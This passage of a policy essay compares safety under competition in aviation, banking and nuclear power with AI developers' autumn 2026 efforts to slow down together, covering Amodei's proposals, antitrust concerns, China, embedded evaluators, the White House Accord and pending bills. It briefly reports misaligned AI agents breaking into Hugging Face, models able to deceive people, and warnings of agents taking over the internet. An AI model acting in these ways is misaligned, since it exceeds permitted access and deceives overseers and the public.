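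The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report. Current and former Boeing employees told the committee that the company had cared less about engineering and more about finance since a merger in 1997. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded to test the plane properly. Investors can put pressure on a company even if it has no close rival.

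### Airline profits and bank failures

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the effect of financial pressure on airline safety with much more data than a single disaster provides. She studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline's profit margin in one year predicted its accidents in the next. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her sample, had about 7% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

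Rose found a stronger link between lower profits and more accidents when she compared each airline with itself over time. This suggests that falling profits lead to more accidents, and not just that good managers are better at both profits and safety. The effect seemed largest at smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the biggest. She suggests that the biggest airlines may get more scrutiny from the FAA or may find it easier to raise money for safety.

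A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. Managers who can just reach a target may be more tempted to save on maintenance than those who have already missed it badly.

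Both studies measure profits, and a company can lose money for reasons other than competition. The best evidence on competition in Rose's data comes from 1978, when Congress let American airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Competition increased sharply, but she found no rise in the risk of accidents. The FAA still set safety rules for every airline, and none could hide a crash. So more competition doesn't necessarily make an industry more dangerous if someone enforces a minimum standard and failures are obvious.

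Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risks. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, reasoned that a bank expecting large future profits has more to lose by failing. Suppose those profits are worth 100 to the bank's owners, and a gamble would add 5 to this year's expected profit but carry a 10% chance of failure. The bank refuses, because the expected loss is 10. If competition reduces the value of its future profits to 40, the expected loss is only 4, and the bank accepts. Insured depositors have little reason to object, since the government will repay them.

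Keeley tested the idea with data on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986, and found that banks took more risk as the value of their future profits fell. But Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, judged the wider evidence mixed and described an opposite effect. Banks with few competitors can charge higher interest, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects and makes them more likely to default. Havránek and Žigraiová, in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, later combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. Overall, the estimates suggested little connection between competition and stability, though they varied with how researchers defined the two.

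Keeley's reasoning gives some hope about AI companies, because a firm worth more than a trillion dollars has a lot to lose. But a bank can protect its future profits by being careful, whereas an AI company that expects to lose its customers if it falls behind may think it has to go fast to protect its own.

### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

The nuclear operators had several advantages at once, and no other group had them all.

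| | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Boeing and the 737 MAX | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accident | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Two crashes | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Inspection | Teams from INPO | Self-assessment | FAA, partly through Boeing's staff | Outsiders, mostly by invitation |
| Penalties | Higher premiums, shame, possible closure | No expulsions | Grounding after the second crash | Mainly lost sales and reputation |
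| Companies | Dozens | About 180 | Two main rivals | Five American, several Chinese |
| Competition for customers | Very little | Considerable | Intense | Intense |
| Regulator in reserve | Strong | Not part of the program | Strong on paper | No US agency that can close an unsafe developer |

As with nuclear operators, an accident at one AI company could hurt the others' business. But nuclear operators feared that the public and the regulator could close the whole industry. AI companies have less reason to expect a shutdown, because millions of customers depend on their products and governments worry about falling behind other countries. If the companies expect to stay open after a rival's accident, their common interest in safety is weaker.

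They are also harder to inspect. An experienced engineer can recognize a badly maintained pump, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model has dangerous goals. Inspectors could still check simpler things, such as whether a company monitors its agents or runs the safety tests it has promised. At present a developer can usually decide what outsiders see, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei has proposed for every company, would more closely resemble INPO's teams.

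Penalties would be the hardest part of INPO to copy. INPO could rely on an insurer and a federal agency to penalize careless members, but insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. A club of AI companies could expel a careless member, but that company might then sell more by ignoring the club's rules. For expulsion to deter it, the company would have to lose something valuable, such as access to chips or permission to sell its models, which only governments or suppliers could take away.

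An agreement between AI companies should be easier to monitor because there are so few of them. But having few competitors does not guarantee caution, as Boeing showed when it had only one main rival. Cooperation is also possible among many companies, since dozens of nuclear operators managed it. AI companies could probably cooperate in the same way if none of them lost customers by slowing down, which would require a common rule.

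In all these industries, people also had time to learn from accidents. The airlines Rose studied had almost a thousand accidents over three decades, about 120 of them fatal, while the accident rate fell by about 7% a year. Nuclear operators reformed after an accident that killed nobody. The break-ins of 2026 may give AI companies a similar chance to learn, but if a misaligned system's first serious failure is a catastrophe, nobody will be able to reform the industry afterwards.

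## The attempt to slow down together in autumn 2026

Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the whole industry to slow down. The leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours. Four competitors had now declared a shared interest in survival. If that interest is enough to make companies restrain themselves, these four should have done so in the months that followed.

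### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, he thought it made little sense because developers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to study misalignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

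Two things persuaded him that developers needed the time now. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents behaves. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

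He proposed three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check training and safety practices, and report incidents | Each developer |
| Coordination between companies | Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Rival developers, with government help |
| Coordination between states | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can check compliance | Governments |

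Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify, but a company could admit evaluators and keep developing as fast as before. Amodei relied on the other two steps to slow development, and Anthropic could not take those alone.

He listed four levels of agreement between states, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian news report: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing of models, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He thought the last was unlikely in the near future because a country could cheat without the others noticing.

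### What the rivals said

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and that Sam Altman followed with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". Meta, the fifth American developer, was not among them.

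Only Altman made a specific promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. None of the three named a speed, a date or a model that their company would delay, and Musk's three-word statement is compatible with almost any policy.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But this situation is closer to a stag hunt, since assurance would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma.

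David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their words were a bid for regulation in their own favor. That accusation is too harsh, since a company that would slow down if its rivals did could sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to go first. But the dare is a reasonable test of how much the companies would do without a common rule.

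### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow down together have to worry about the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It restricts agreements between competitors because such agreements often raise prices and reduce choice. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection.

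Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss limits without being accused of collusion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that an American waiver would not cover Europe, where the companies have nobody to ask for one.

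Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. By September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' own public statements.

The lawsuit may fail, but it shows that when companies in a stag hunt give each other the reassurance they need, anything they say can become evidence of an illegal agreement. American law does generally let a company copy a rival's decision, as long as each decides for itself. That is enough for Fudenberg and Koh's two companies, but real companies would find it harder because they can't easily settle what counts as slow without talking about it.

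### Who would gain from a slowdown

Several critics think the companies want a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a different structure for safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies because only large, established ones could afford to comply.

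President Trump argued the opposite, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha replies that the economist George Stigler answered this half a century ago, when he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

The change in Anthropic's competitive position supports the suspicion. In 2023, when Amodei saw no point in slowing down, OpenAI was well ahead. By September 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front, and a slowdown that binds every company equally tends to preserve their order.

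Even a useful safety agreement would look a lot like a cartel. In Gan's model, the common rule that makes catastrophe much less likely is also the one that maximizes the companies' joint profits, so the companies' gain doesn't prove that the public would lose. Whether the public loses depends on the terms. An agreement to fix prices would take money from customers, whereas a limit on training stronger models would leave companies free to compete on the price and quality of the ones they have. Such a limit would, however, make it harder for a newcomer to overtake them.

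Amodei also opposes two protections that established companies often want from regulation. He says states should be free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes both passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is often critical of Anthropic but strongly agrees with him on these points.

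Another objection is that the companies have money at stake. A warning that a product may be powerful enough to take over the internet might impress investors. David Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but still did not delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

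AI stocks fell the week after the essay appeared, so if it was meant as an advertisement, it worked badly at first. By late November, investors seemed untroubled by a delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day Amodei announced that the company had postponed work on its next model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Other news may have moved the price, but the rise gives little support to the claim that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down for a few weeks.

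### Whether Chinese companies would overtake

Amodei concedes that companies in democratic countries can slow down by no more than their lead over China. If they slowed by more, he writes, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. A developer that believes this will consider a rule incomplete even if it covers every American company.

The most detailed reply, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American companies, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they didn't benefit from American companies going first. They catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and partly by adopting methods that others have already proven.

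If American companies delayed each new model's release by six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would allow time for testing, but capabilities inside the companies would keep growing as fast as before. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would slow that growth. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each advance needs several times as much computing as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its computing would fall behind by less than one might expect.

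These are estimates for an untested situation. They suggest that a slowdown of some months would be acceptable without China's agreement, but they would not justify one lasting several years.

Amodei also wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips. Sinha doubts that this would produce restraint. He applies Roussel and colleagues' model and concludes that a follower stops exploiting a leader's pause when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. He notes that Amodei's essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but they have not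 agreed to limit the speed of AI development.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic took its own step fairly quickly. By October 15 it had given six METR employees Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they hide. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The final terms were better than that report suggested, but they don't extend to every evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit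 reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept the promise of employee-like access, because even a company with good intentions has trade secrets to protect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents.

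The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It points out that METR is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of the evaluators. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has a strong reason not to upset it. METR's ties are less direct, and in November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which reflected badly on a company that had promised to slow down.

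Karpf's main complaint is that evaluators can't punish anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because a government can impose serious penalties. INPO's inspectors had a similar advantage, since a federal agency could close a nuclear plant.

Even without such backing, evaluators could reassure each company that its rivals weren't racing in secret, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. Every leading developer would have to let evaluators in, because an evaluator working only at Anthropic can't tell Anthropic what Google or SpaceXAI is doing. The evaluators would also have to measure the same things at each company.

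### The White House Accord

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On September 29 he offered the companies a milder alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

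The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the agreement, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee all this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that Trump called the agreement morally binding, though it creates no new legal requirements.

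CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies set on December 3.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| By December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
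| By January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| By January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outside auditors make the Accord stronger than the chemical industry's early program, in which companies assessed themselves. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one.

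Better monitoring might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race because it contains no speed limit. The Accord is also weaker in one respect than the commitments the same five developers made in Seoul, because its four kinds of control require companies to find and fix problems but don't say when a company has to stop.

### Rules that would bind every developer

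By late November, both Amodei and OpenAI were asking for more than the Accord. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing more generally. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

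On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposed an agreement in which developers would promise not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

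Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measures its own on private code, so outsiders can't verify the results. Antitrust law may also forbid such an agreement between competitors, while a law that imposed the same limits would not need the companies to agree.

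Democrats made sweeping gains in the November elections, which improved the prospects for a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. The table also includes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that goes much further.

| Proposal | How it would restrain developers |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | A regulator could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
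| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Sanders's bill | Advanced development would pause, and superintelligence would be illegal |

None of these is law. Approval before release would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which is the danger Amodei and Pachocki emphasize. The SAFE AI Act addresses this danger more directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in early 2027, that would be the second half of 2028. Amodei's warning about the internet covered the period up to September 2027, and Pachocki thinks AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. Trump also opposes broad restrictions,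 and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

### Whether anyone slowed down

The two leading companies delayed some work. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The company had already begun moving staff to safety and security after the attack on Hugging Face, so Amodei's appeal may not have caused the pause.

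Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but continued smaller research projects. It said it would wait longer if its safety work was not going well enough. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

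The six-week delay is about twice as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June, so the company could lose first place because of it. The delay is better evidence of restraint than anything the four leaders said in September.

Developers still kept introducing new models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not publicly known to have delayed anything comparable.

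The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even Anthropic's efforts are far too small. After Amodei's first essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he should stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised Amodei's proposed speed in the analogy from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

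Häggström was provoked by a pledge to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a decisive level of capability. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he said could greatly reduce the risk.

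Amodei thinks a developer should wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, with no common rule to hold back its rivals, is waiting 14, less than a quarter as long. He calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, so some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure. Reuters attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. If Reuters is mostly right, the difference is a rough measure of how much competition shortens the wait at a developer that understands the danger.

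The easiest step spread fastest, with OpenAI matching the promise of evaluators within hours. But OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training at different times and for their own reasons, and neither delay is known to have depended on what the other company did. OpenAI complained in November that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Companies might behave like this if they would gladly slow down together but couldn't check on each other, or if they would race whatever their rivals did but could accept a short delay. Anthropic's decision in January will give a better indication of which is true, especially if it extends the delay and OpenAI has to choose between matching it and taking the lead.
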